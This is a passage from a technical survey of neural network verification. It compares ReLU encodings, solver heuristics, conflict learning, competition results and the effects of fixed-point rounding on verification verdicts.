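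Solving the linear programs was also a bottleneck. In the original, larger version of the digit network, computing one bound for a single neuron took more than 30 minutes, and Planet must compute bounds for every neuron before it starts searching.

### Mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with bounds l < 0 < h, one variable b that must be 0 or 1 is enough:

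y ≥ 0

y ≥ u

y ≤ h·b

y ≤ u − l(1 − b)

If b = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ u, which together with y ≥ u gives y = u. If b = 0, the third line forces y to zero, and y ≥ u then means u ≤ 0. In each case the other upper limit on y has no effect. Optimisation researchers call this a big-M encoding because a large enough constant M, here h or −l, can switch a constraint off.

A mixed-integer solver starts by letting b be any number between 0 and 1. This relaxation is exactly the triangle. To see why, rearrange the last two lines as limits on b:

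y/h ≤ b ≤ (u − l − y)/(−l)

A suitable b exists if the left side is no greater than the right. Multiplying both sides by −lh, which is positive, gives −ly ≤ h(u − l) − hy, and therefore

y ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l)

The other two inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ u, are in the encoding already.

The strength of the encoding therefore depends on the bounds. In their comparison with Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used one very large constant M for every ReLU. With M = 1,000, the top side of the triangle becomes y ≤ (u + 1,000)/2, which allows an output of 500 at u = 0. For the sum of absolute values, the solver can then derive only that pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ 1,000.

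Even slightly loose bounds can force the solver to start splitting. If the solver has bounds of −B and B for every ReLU input, the relaxation gives pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ B, and the whole sum is at most nB. This refutes the query y ≥ n + 0.5 only if B is below 1 + 0.5/n. With 20 inputs, B must be below 1.025, so bounds that are 3% too wide don't refute the query.

Stronger formulations bound a neuron's output using its individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. Take y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The weighted sum ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. The inequalities y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂ also hold for every allowed input, and the second forces the output to 0 at that point.

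Ross Anderson and colleagues derived the inequalities of this kind for any neuron whose inputs lie in a box. Together they give the tightest possible relaxation of one neuron in terms of its inputs. There can be exponentially many, but the solver can add them as needed. It solves the relaxation, quickly finds an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. Like the triangle, these inequalities describe one neuron at a time, so the relaxation still doesn't capture how neurons in the same layer depend on each other.

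### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps the method of repairing constraints first and splitting later, and extends it from ReLUs to any piecewise linear activation function. Marabou 2.0, a major revision from 2024, combines the three methods. It propagates linear bounds through the network and can pass a query to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. It can also produce proofs that a separate program checks, which addresses the weakness Katz and colleagues had acknowledged in Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic.

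Even with native support for ReLUs, at least one version of the tool still times out on some ACAS Xu queries. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* is a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that translates one specification for several verifiers. In its runs, which had a ten-minute limit, Marabou timed out on property 1 for the first of the 45 networks, while another verifier, nnenum, proved it. On property 3, Marabou timed out on the same network but proved the property for a second one, and nnenum proved it for both.

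### A result in favour of the conditional

One experiment seems to contradict the case for treating ReLUs as constraints. Sena and colleagues compared ESBMC, which encodes each ReLU as a conditional, with Marabou and Neurify on the first ACAS Xu property. Neurify computes bounds with linear expressions and relaxations, and splits ReLUs where the bounds are too loose. The property is true for all 45 networks:

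| Tool | How it handles ReLUs | Arithmetic of the network | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | Conditionals, with added intervals | 32-bit fixed point | 45 | 0 |
| Marabou | ReLU constraints | Real numbers | 32 | 13 |
| Neurify | Linear relaxation and splitting | Real numbers | 45 | 0 |

ESBMC was considerably faster than Marabou. Neurify was faster than ESBMC on most networks when it could use up to 22 processors. The researchers then restricted it to one thread, like ESBMC, and ESBMC was faster on 24 of the 45. (Their link for Neurify leads to the code of ReluVal, an earlier tool from the same group, so they may have tested that instead.)

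The comparison favoured the other tools in some respects. Sena and colleagues chose property 1 because it had caused Marabou and Neurify the fewest timeouts. They could not include other verifiers for fixed-point networks because they found no reliable source code for any of them. If a device uses the fixed-point format, ESBMC's proof applies to that device, whereas a proof about real numbers may not.

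But ESBMC solved a different problem from Marabou and Neurify, which had to handle the original weights. ESBMC's 32-bit format had only four fractional bits, because the researchers needed the other 28 to avoid overflow. Every value was therefore a multiple of 1/16, and many small weights were rounded to zero. Neurons then depend on fewer inputs, which can make their ReLUs stable.

The format may also have left very few inputs to check. The CAISAR tutorial gives the input ranges for property 1 after the scaling used to train the networks:

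| Input | Scaled range | Multiples of 1/16 in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.6 to 0.680 | 1 |
| Angle to intruder | −0.5 to 0.5 | 17 |
| Intruder's heading | −0.5 to 0.5 | 17 |
| Own speed | 0.45 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Intruder's speed | −0.5 to −0.45 | 1 |

This makes 17 × 17 = 289 possible inputs. A program could run the network on all of them in a fraction of a second, without a solver. However, it is unclear whether ESBMC's runs used this scaling. Sena and colleagues write that their framework scales inputs to between 0 and 1. If those values mark the ends of each input's full range, two distances fit instead of one, which makes 578 possible inputs. If the inputs stayed in feet and radians, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁴. The experiment's weight as evidence depends heavily on which of these counts is right.

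The researchers also added intervals from Frama-C to the code, so ESBMC did not work from conditionals alone. These intervals may have fixed many ReLU phases before the solver started. ESBMC took almost the same time on every network. The researchers attribute this to its well-optimised formulas, but coarse rounding and precomputed intervals would also explain it, because both leave less to search. The experiment did not separate these causes.

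All 13 of Marabou's failures were on networks for a time until loss of vertical separation of at least 40 seconds and a previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". Marabou proved the property for only three of the 16 networks in this group. ESBMC's results showed no such pattern, either because of the conditional encoding or because rounding the weights had made those networks easy to verify. Running Marabou on the rounded weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

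The result also covers only one true property and tools from 2021. It does not show how ESBMC performs on the other nine properties or how quickly it finds counterexamples in these networks. Manino and colleagues found that software verifiers have kept improving on neural network code over the years, despite some setbacks, so current versions could produce a different result on the same test.

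## Choosing splits and learning from them

When bounds and relaxations don't settle a query, the verifier has to split it into cases. The size of the search depends on which splits it chooses and how much it learns from the branches that fail.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers (tools that always reach an answer if they have enough time) use branch and bound. They keep a list of subproblems, each consisting of the original query and the phases fixed so far. At first the list contains only the query itself. The verifier then repeats these steps:

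1. Take a subproblem and compute bounds on its neurons and outputs, with a linear relaxation for every ReLU whose phase is open.
2. If the bounds rule out a violation, discard the subproblem.
3. If a concrete input violates the property, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and add two subproblems to the list, one for each phase.

If no subproblems remain, the property holds. With k unstable ReLUs, the search can still produce 2^k leaves, but discarding a subproblem after d splits removes up to 2^(k−d) of them. A solver that uses plain conditionals searches the same kind of tree but usually has to go deeper before it can rule out a branch.

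Swisa and Katz use a toy network to show why the choice in step 4 matters. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

u₁ = 2x₁, u₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(u₂) − ReLU(u₁)

The verifier must determine whether y can be −0.5 or less. If it splits on the first ReLU, x₁ is at most 0 in the inactive half, and so is u₂. Both ReLUs therefore return zero, y is 0, and the verifier can discard this half immediately. If it splits on the second ReLU instead, it cannot discard either half.

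The second ReLU still isn't a bad choice here, because the query is satisfiable and both halves of the split contain counterexamples. The point (0.3, 0.7) gives y = −0.6 in the inactive half, and (1, 0) gives y = −1 in the active half, so the verifier can start with either. The active half requires x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, which makes the first ReLU active, although Swisa and Katz write that this split leaves the first ReLU's phase open in both halves.

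An unsatisfiable query gives a clearer comparison of tree sizes. Ask whether y can reach 0.1 (its true maximum is 0):

- **First ReLU first.** The inactive half again gives y = 0. In the active half, the triangle relaxation of the second ReLU still allows y = 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, so the verifier has to split again. The tree has three leaves.
- **Second ReLU first.** In the inactive half, y = −ReLU(u₁), which is never positive. In the active half, y = −x₁ − x₂, which is never positive either. The tree has two leaves.

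The best first split therefore depends on the query as well as the network.

### Heuristics for picking a ReLU

Swisa and Katz list four heuristics that current verifiers use:

| Heuristic | Which ReLU it prefers |
|---|---|
| Polarity | The one whose bounds are most evenly balanced around zero |
| BaBSR | The one whose split should tighten the bounds most |
| Sum of infeasibilities | The one that the current relaxed solution violates most |
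| Pseudo-impact | The one whose earlier splits had the largest effect |

The size of the triangle relaxation explains the idea behind polarity. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 when the input is zero, although the true output is 0. If the input lies between −0.1 and 1.9, a range of the same width, the triangle allows only 0.095. Splitting removes this error, so it removes more error from the first ReLU, whose range is balanced around zero. Li and Li give priority to ReLUs with a low score |h + l|/(h − l), which is 0 for the first ReLU and 0.9 for the second. The score doesn't include the weights that follow the ReLU, so it can favour a neuron that hardly affects the output.

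A verifier normally uses one heuristic for the whole search. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train a program that chooses each split. The program receives the current bounds and existing heuristics' scores for each candidate ReLU, along with the search depth and the number of open ReLUs. It then picks a ReLU and the phase to try first.

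The reward is a penalty, given once the verifier has finished the subtree below a split. If k ReLUs were open, a full subtree would contain 2^k − 1 splits, and the penalty is the fraction of these that the verifier made. With ten open ReLUs and 31 splits, the penalty is 31/1,023, or about 0.03. Training from scratch was too slow, so the program first imitated the existing heuristics and then explored on its own.

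The researchers built this into Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu, with one hour per query on a single processor. One set of queries covered the first four safety properties, and the other covered robustness on one of the networks. They trained a separate program for each set, using about 5% of its queries:

| Heuristic | Safety queries solved (of 170) | Average time | Robustness queries solved (of 2,970) | Average time |
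|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

The averages count each timeout as one hour. The learned heuristic was the best on both sets, but it took only 10% and 6% less time than polarity. The paper's abstract reports fewer solver iterations, but on the safety queries the learned heuristic took more iterations than polarity or BaBSR. Training took about two hours per program. Compared with polarity, the learned heuristic saved nearly four hours in total on the safety queries and about 17 on the robustness queries, so training is worthwhile when someone has many queries about the same network.

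### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also divide the input box, for example by halving its widest side, and check each part separately. The property holds if it holds on every part. Halving an input range narrows the ranges of all the neurons that depend on it, so one split can stabilise many ReLUs. Splitting the input also works for smooth activation functions, which have no phases to split on.

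Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once produces 32 boxes. Halving each pixel of a 28 × 28 image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴, and each ReLU might still be unstable in many of them. For an image network, splitting on the ReLUs that affect the output most usually makes more sense. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool PyRAT splits inputs for smaller networks and ReLUs for larger ones. Another tool, CORA, splits both at the same time.

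Phase splitting must end because there are only finitely many ReLUs, but input splitting may never end. For example, the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always returns x, but repeatedly halving the input range cannot prove that the output never exceeds x for x between −1 and 2. Halving never puts a boundary exactly at 0, so one box always contains 0 in its interior. In that box both ReLUs are unstable, and the triangles allow an output slightly above x. One phase split on either ReLU puts the boundary at 0 and completes the proof.

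### Clauses from failed branches

Suppose a verifier makes ReLU 1 active, ReLU 2 inactive and ReLU 3 active, and then finds that this branch contains no counterexample. It can record the failure as a conflict clause:

(1 inactive) ∨ (2 active) ∨ (3 inactive)

This clause is useless in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch already differs from the failed one in at least one of these decisions. The clause becomes useful if the verifier can shorten it. If ReLU 1 had nothing to do with the contradiction, the clause is

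(2 active) ∨ (3 inactive)

Now it also applies where ReLU 1 is inactive. When the search makes ReLU 2 inactive there, ReLU 3 must be inactive too, so the verifier skips the case where ReLU 3 is active.

NeuralSAT bases its whole search on such clauses. It follows the DPLL(T) design, but its theory solver uses over-approximations of the network's behaviour. It came second out of seven tools in the 2025 competition, solving 2,437 queries in the regular track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it came fourth out of 13. Both competition reports list the same version of its code, so its rank may have dropped only because other tools improved. The rankings compare whole tools and don't isolate the benefit of clause learning.

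α,β-CROWN learns from failed branches with BICCOS, a method that Duo Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It expresses each conflict as a cutting plane, a linear inequality that excludes the failed combination. Let rᵢ be the phase variable of ReLU i, equal to 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. For the three-ReLU conflict the inequality is

r₁ − r₂ + r₃ ≤ 1

The failed combination gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, which violates the inequality, and every other combination satisfies it. Unlike a clause, the inequality also constrains undecided ReLUs, whose phase variables can take values between 0 and 1 in the relaxation. For example, if r₁ = 1 and r₃ = 0.8, then r₂ must be at least 0.8.

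Marabou has a method called PICID for finding which decisions caused a failure. By Farkas's lemma, when a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. If a decision's constraints have zero weight in this sum, the contradiction doesn't depend on that decision, so Marabou can leave it out of the clause.

### Looking ahead for lemmas

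All these methods learn only after a branch fails. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) look for useful facts before the search begins. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU in each phase in turn and recomputes the bounds. If one phase is impossible, the ReLU must be in the other. If fixing a phase forces another ReLU into a particular phase, the verifier records an implication.

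In the toy network, making the first ReLU inactive forces the second to be inactive. It follows that if the second is active, so is the first. Swisa and Katz overlooked this in their description of the example.

A SAT solver combines the implications and checks them against the phases fixed in each branch. The verifier also uses the implications to shorten its conflict clauses. If a clause rules out a combination of three phases and one of them follows from the other two, the clause needs only those two. When the search has established new phases for the whole query, the verifier can repeat the lookahead with tighter bounds.

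Davis and Wu added this to Marabou, which already had PICID, and to α,β-CROWN, which already had BICCOS:

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved, before → after | Counterexamples, before → after | Timeouts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR (three networks) | 274 → 279 | 264 → 264 | 62 → 57 |
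| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 43 → 43 | 26 → 22 |

Marabou's gains are large on the first two benchmarks. On SafeNLP, a set of small sentence classifiers, it gained 24 proofs but lost 21 counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute the losses to a change in the search order, which can delay the chance discovery of a counterexample. On the image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN finds its counterexamples with a fast attack before it starts splitting, so the new method could not affect them. α,β-CROWN's gains were small, perhaps because its existing bounds and cuts left less to discover. The experiment does not measure BICCOS's contribution, since both versions of α,β-CROWN used it.

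### Incremental conditionals in ESBMC

Sena and colleagues tried a related idea in ESBMC. SMT solvers keep their constraints on a stack, where "push" marks the current position and "pop" retracts everything added since. This lets a model checker test a ReLU's conditional as it builds the formula. It pushes the guard, checks whether the guard is consistent with the constraints so far, and retracts it. If the guard can have only one value, the checker can drop the other branch of the conditional.

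In the earlier program with three ReLUs, this removes two of the three conditionals. On the networks Sena and colleagues tested, however, the extra solver calls took more time than the pruning saved.

Testing both values of every guard takes up to two solver calls per ReLU, or 600 for an ACAS Xu network. Testing a guard in the sixth layer involves all the undecided conditionals in the first five, so it can be nearly as hard as the original query. For a truly unstable ReLU, the calls eliminate neither branch because both guard values are possible.

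Lookahead also runs two tests per ReLU, but Davis and Wu limit the effort on each. In Marabou, each test is one pass of bound propagation and a feasibility check of at most 400 simplex pivots. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier moves on. Lookahead took 2.6% of the total running time on ACAS Xu and 19.2% on MNIST. Each test can also yield implications about many other ReLUs, whereas ESBMC's test concerns only one guard.

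### Reusing conflicts in related queries

Verifiers often answer a series of similar queries. For instance, a tool can use binary search to find the largest radius at which a network is robust around an image, with one query for each radius it tries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse the conflict clauses from one query in later ones.

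Reusing a learned clause in a new query is safe if the new query refines the old one, meaning that the network is the same and the new input region and set of forbidden outputs lie within the old ones. If no input within radius 0.05 produces a forbidden output under some combination of phases, no input within radius 0.03 does either. A query with radius 0.08 cannot use the clause, because the larger region may contain such an input. In a binary search over the radius, each query can therefore reuse clauses only from queries with a larger radius.

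Even a clause that lists every decision on a failed path can be useful, because the new search may split on the ReLUs in a different order. A SAT solver checks the inherited clauses at each step and either discards the branch or fixes more phases.

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without this reuse on three tasks:

- **Robustness radius.** For 1,000 MNIST images and a network with layers of 256 neurons, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. The number of images for which Marabou found the radius within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
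- **Input splitting.** The 491 queries came from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When a query timed out, Marabou halved its input region and tried again, and both halves inherited the clauses. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.9.
- **Explanations.** The task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to fix the classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts, and for these the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

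Input splitting gained the most, although the verifier recorded only about eight conflicts per task on average. Each half of a split region is a refinement of that region, so the verifier can reuse everything it learned there. In the explanation task, many queries are not refinements of earlier ones.

### Reusing conflicts after compression

Reuse is harder when the network changes, because a combination of phases that was impossible in the original may become possible. Developers often make such changes when they compress a network for a small device by rounding its weights (quantization) or removing connections (pruning).

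Li and Li's method, MUC-G4, therefore rechecks each conflict on the compressed network. While verifying the original network, it reduces every failed branch to a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of phase decisions that leads to a contradiction but would not if any one were removed. It then tests whether each core still leads to a contradiction in the compressed network, using relaxations for the ReLUs outside the core. If every core does, the cores again cover all activation patterns and the property is proved. If a core fails the test, the solver searches only the part of the tree that the core had excluded.

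For quantized ACAS Xu networks and the first two properties, at least 95% of the cores remained valid in 94% of cases. Pruning invalidated more cores. When Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small MNIST networks, fewer than a fifth of the cores remained valid in one-sixth of cases.

The average speedup was 14.1× for the quantized networks and 9.2× for the pruned ones. These figures need some caution because the baseline was the researchers' own combination of a SAT solver and a linear-programming solver, run without the cores, and they acknowledge that its performance may be unsatisfactory. They also left out queries on which both versions timed out. In three of the pruned cases, the old cores misdirected the search and made it much slower.

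### The strongest verifiers in 2026

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The five tools that solved the most were:

| Tool | Solved in 2026 | Solved in 2025 | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 2,575 | Linear bounds on a graphics processor, splitting and cuts |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | – | Several kinds of bounds, mixed-integer programming and splitting |
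| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 2,092 | Bounds from zonotopes (symmetric polytopes) and splitting |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 2,437 | Clause learning with over-approximations |
| Bright | 2,048 (61%) | – | Linear bounds on a graphics processor and splitting |

The 2025 track had only 16 benchmarks, so the increase in solved queries does not measure progress. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

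The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
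| Neural networks in computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |

Vibecheck also solved all 80 queries about the 275-parameter network, but the next best tool solved nine. A network with millions of parameters can be easy to verify if the input region leaves few relevant ReLUs unstable. The hardest queries were about image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The organisers deliberately included queries on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 in the competition.

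One entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, but it never splits. It proved 120 malware properties, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, and on SafeNLP 161 of 418. (SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for some of the difference.)

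None of the 13 tools is described as passing the network's conditionals to a general-purpose SMT solver. SobolBox calls Z3, but only to read the input bounds and to compare estimated output ranges with the property. NeuralSAT is the closest to an SMT solver, but it replaces the arithmetic component with one designed for neural networks. It solved all 100 queries in a benchmark made from random SAT formulas, where clause learning should help, but so did Vibecheck, whose description does not mention clause learning.

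The leading tools have kept the SMT idea of learning from conflicts but dropped the if-then-else encoding. The competition's file format began as a subset of SMT-LIB, but a new version with its own grammar is now replacing it.

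## Fixed-point and floating-point networks

The if-then-else encoding is worth keeping mainly because it can model the arithmetic a device executes. Most specialised verifiers assume real numbers, but a bit-vector or floating-point formula can represent exactly how the device rounds the products and sums around each ReLU.

Linear relaxations do not carry over easily to fixed-point networks. A clipped ReLU has three straight pieces over the reals, but in fixed point its graph is a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) gives this as the reason linear programming becomes extremely inefficient on quantized networks, which typically use 4- to 8-bit fixed-point numbers.

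### A property that rounding breaks

In the earlier example from Sena and colleagues, rounding pushed the output of the two-ReLU network below the required 2.7. The verdict depends on how the program rounds the inputs, 0.749 and 0.498, to multiples of 1/64:

| | Real numbers | Inputs rounded down | Inputs rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.749 | 47/64 | 48/64 |
| x₂ | 0.498 | 31/64 | 32/64 |
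| 2x₁ − 3x₂ | 0.004 | 1/64 | 0 |
| x₁ + 4x₂ | 2.741 | 171/64 | 176/64 |
| Output | 2.745 | 172/64 = 2.6875 | 176/64 = 2.75 |

Rounding down breaks the property, while rounding to the nearest multiple preserves it. (Sena and colleagues print the output as 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64 but leads to the same verdict.) The threshold is 172.8 in units of 1/64, so if the program also rounds the threshold down, the comparison becomes 172 ≥ 172 and the property holds again.

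In this example only the inputs lose precision, because the weights are whole numbers. A larger network usually rounds in every layer. Each neuron adds up its products in a wide register and then shifts the result right to drop the extra fractional bits. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) describes this step as rounding towards zero but encodes it as an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down. For −3 shifted by one bit, rounding towards zero gives −1, while the arithmetic shift gives −2.

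Adding bits does not always bring a value closer to the one a verifier computed over the reals. Rounding to the nearest representable value turns 5/16 into 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. Verdicts can also alternate as bits are added. One of Sena and colleagues' robustness properties for the iris network holds at 6 bits, fails at 7, holds at 8, fails from 9 to 11 and holds from 12 bits on.

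Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often a real-valued verdict is wrong for the quantized network. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and compared Reluplex's answers for the real-valued version with exact answers for the quantized ones. On 244 images, the two disagreed as follows:

| Word length | Only the quantized network has an attack | Only the real-valued network has one |
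|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 bits | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 bits | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Much of the disagreement at six bits probably comes from ordinary loss of accuracy, since that network classified only 73.4% of the unperturbed images correctly. At 9 and 10 bits the verdicts nearly always agreed, but a fifth of the attacks found on the real-valued network did not work on the quantized one.

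Rounding can also affect a network in ways that test accuracy doesn't reflect. In another experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores. They put two copies of it into one formula and gave both the same inputs except for gender, to find how far their predictions could differ. The largest difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, although the average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout.

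### One ReLU and one multiplication in clauses

After bit-blasting, a ReLU is a very small part of the circuit. It needs three clauses for each bit except the sign bit, for a total of 21 clauses at 8 bits and 93 at 32 bits.

A multiplier is much larger. Binary long multiplication of two w-bit numbers first needs w² "and" gates, one for each pair of bits. It then adds up the w rows with w(w − 2) full adders and w half adders. A full adder takes three bits and returns their sum as two bits, which requires 14 clauses. A half adder takes two bits and requires seven. At three clauses per "and" gate, the total for 8 bits is

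3 × 64 + 14 × 48 + 7 × 8 = 920

In a network one factor is a weight, which is a constant. The "and" gates then disappear, along with every row that belongs to a zero bit of the weight. If half the weight's bits are ones, an 8-bit product needs three additions of about eight full adders each:

| Operation | Clauses at 8 bits | Clauses at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 21 | 93 |
| Product with a constant weight | about 340 | about 6,700 |
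| Product of two unknown numbers | 920 | 16,736 |

A network also has many more products than ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has about 43 weights per ReLU, so the clauses for its products would outnumber those for its ReLUs by about 700 to 1 at 8 bits and 3,100 to 1 at 32 bits. The additions that combine the products would require still more clauses.

A large circuit does not necessarily require much search, however. Once the SAT solver has fixed all the input bits, every other bit follows without a further decision. Search becomes difficult when each input is only restricted to a range. The sign of a weighted sum is the last bit of a long chain of carries, and the solver can infer little about the range of the whole sum from individual clauses about those carries. Interval arithmetic can sometimes show immediately that a ReLU is always active, but the SAT solver may have to search to establish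 this, and the guard remains undecided until it does.

### Three ways to simplify the formula

Henzinger and colleagues tested three additions to Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding. One removes branches, and the other two simplify the arithmetic.

**Removing dead branches.** Quantized networks usually clip their ReLUs at a ceiling c, here the largest value that fits in the output, so each neuron has two guards. Interval analysis gives bounds l and h on the neuron's rounded sum x, and these determine how much of the nested conditional has to stay:

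| Bounds | What remains | Guards |
|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ c | c | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 and h ≤ c | x | 0 |
| l < 0 < h ≤ c | max(0, x) | 1 |
| 0 ≤ l < c < h | min(c, x) | 1 |
| l < 0 and h > c | max(0, min(c, x)) | 2 |

(The paper prints a much looser condition for the third row, apparently by mistake, which would remove guards that are still open.) The ceiling makes linear abstractions less effective but stops the intervals from growing without limit from layer to layer, so the researchers chose plain intervals.

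A product of two k-bit numbers can need 2k bits, and adding n products needs about log₂ n more. With 6-bit numbers and 784 inputs, the standard allocation is 23 bits per sum. If interval analysis shows that a sum stays between −500 and 900, 11 bits are enough.

An encoding can share multiplications because a neuron's output goes to many neurons in the next layer, often with related weights. Once a formula computes 3x, it can compute 6x by shifting that result left by one bit. Low precision also makes exact repeats fairly common, since two random 8-bit weights are equal about 0.4% of the time.

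The test network recognised handwritten digits with 6-bit arithmetic and had the same layer sizes as Giacobbe and colleagues' classifier. The robustness queries let every pixel change by up to 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. The solver was Boolector, which can use different SAT engines:

| Encoding and SAT engine | Digits solved (of 391) | Median time | Clothing images solved (of 264) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
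| Old encoding, Lingeling | 63 | 8,803 s | 2 | 6,927 s |
| Old encoding, CaDiCaL | 115 | 2,798 s | 52 | 3,105 s |
| New encoding, CaDiCaL | 318 | 5 s | 194 | 4 s |

The paper's reported speedup of three orders of magnitude includes the effect of switching to a better SAT engine. With the same engine, the median time for digits still fell by a factor of about 560. Each median covers only the queries that version solved, so the new encoding's median includes harder queries and the real improvement is probably larger.

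The researchers then switched off one technique at a time on the digit queries:

| Configuration | Solved (of 391) | Total time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Without reduced bit widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without dead-branch removal | 88 | 83.2 h |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

Nearly all the improvement came from removing branches. With only the two arithmetic savings, the solver solved 88 queries, compared with 115 under the old encoding. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that both savings create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector tries before bit-blasting.

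Removing a branch often removes arithmetic as well, so the experiment does not show whether branches slow verification more than arithmetic does. For example, if bounds show that a neuron in the first hidden layer always returns zero, its 32 products in the next layer disappear too. Giacobbe and colleagues also achieved a large speedup by changing only the arithmetic. They regrouped each long sum as a balanced tree, with the same conditionals and the same number of additions, and the median time for their 6-bit network fell from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. Henzinger and colleagues' comparison does not measure this speedup because their old encoding already included the regrouping.

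### Word length and solving time

If the size of the circuit determined the solving time, longer words would always be slower. Giacobbe and colleagues found a steep rise for their digit classifier, again using Boolector and balanced sums:

| Word length | Median time per query |
|---|---|
| 6 bits | 18 min |
| 7 bits | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 bits | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 bits | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 bits | 8 h 58 min |

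The median time grew 30-fold over four extra bits, which they describe as roughly doubling with each bit. The first extra bit multiplied it by almost five and the last by about 1.6. Z3, CVC4 and Yices could not handle even the 6-bit network within the 16-hour limit and the available memory. A convolutional network with 2,238 neurons was feasible at 6 bits, but every query timed out at 7 bits and above.

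Sena and colleagues tested word lengths up to 32 bits and concluded that precision has only a minor effect in practice. Verification times generally increased with word length up to about 15 bits, then showed no overall trend. The time hardly changed with word length for some properties and varied erratically for others.

The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Giacobbe and colleagues stopped at 10 bits, where Sena and colleagues' times were still rising. Those times may also have levelled off later because the networks use lookup tables for tanh and the sigmoid instead of ReLUs. A table with steps of 0.01 has about the same resolution as seven fractional bits. The networks need six or seven integer bits, so words longer than about 14 bits add precision that the tables mostly discard. The verdicts also stabilized at about this length, at 12 bits for the iris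 network and 14 for the vowel network. A ReLU passes every extra bit on to the next layer, so the times for a ReLU network might not level off in the same way.

With 6-bit words, the iris network had no fractional bits, and ESBMC proved every property. Because the inputs lie between 0 and 1, only the values 0 and 1 were left to check. These proofs are correct for the 6-bit network but give almost no information about a more precise one.

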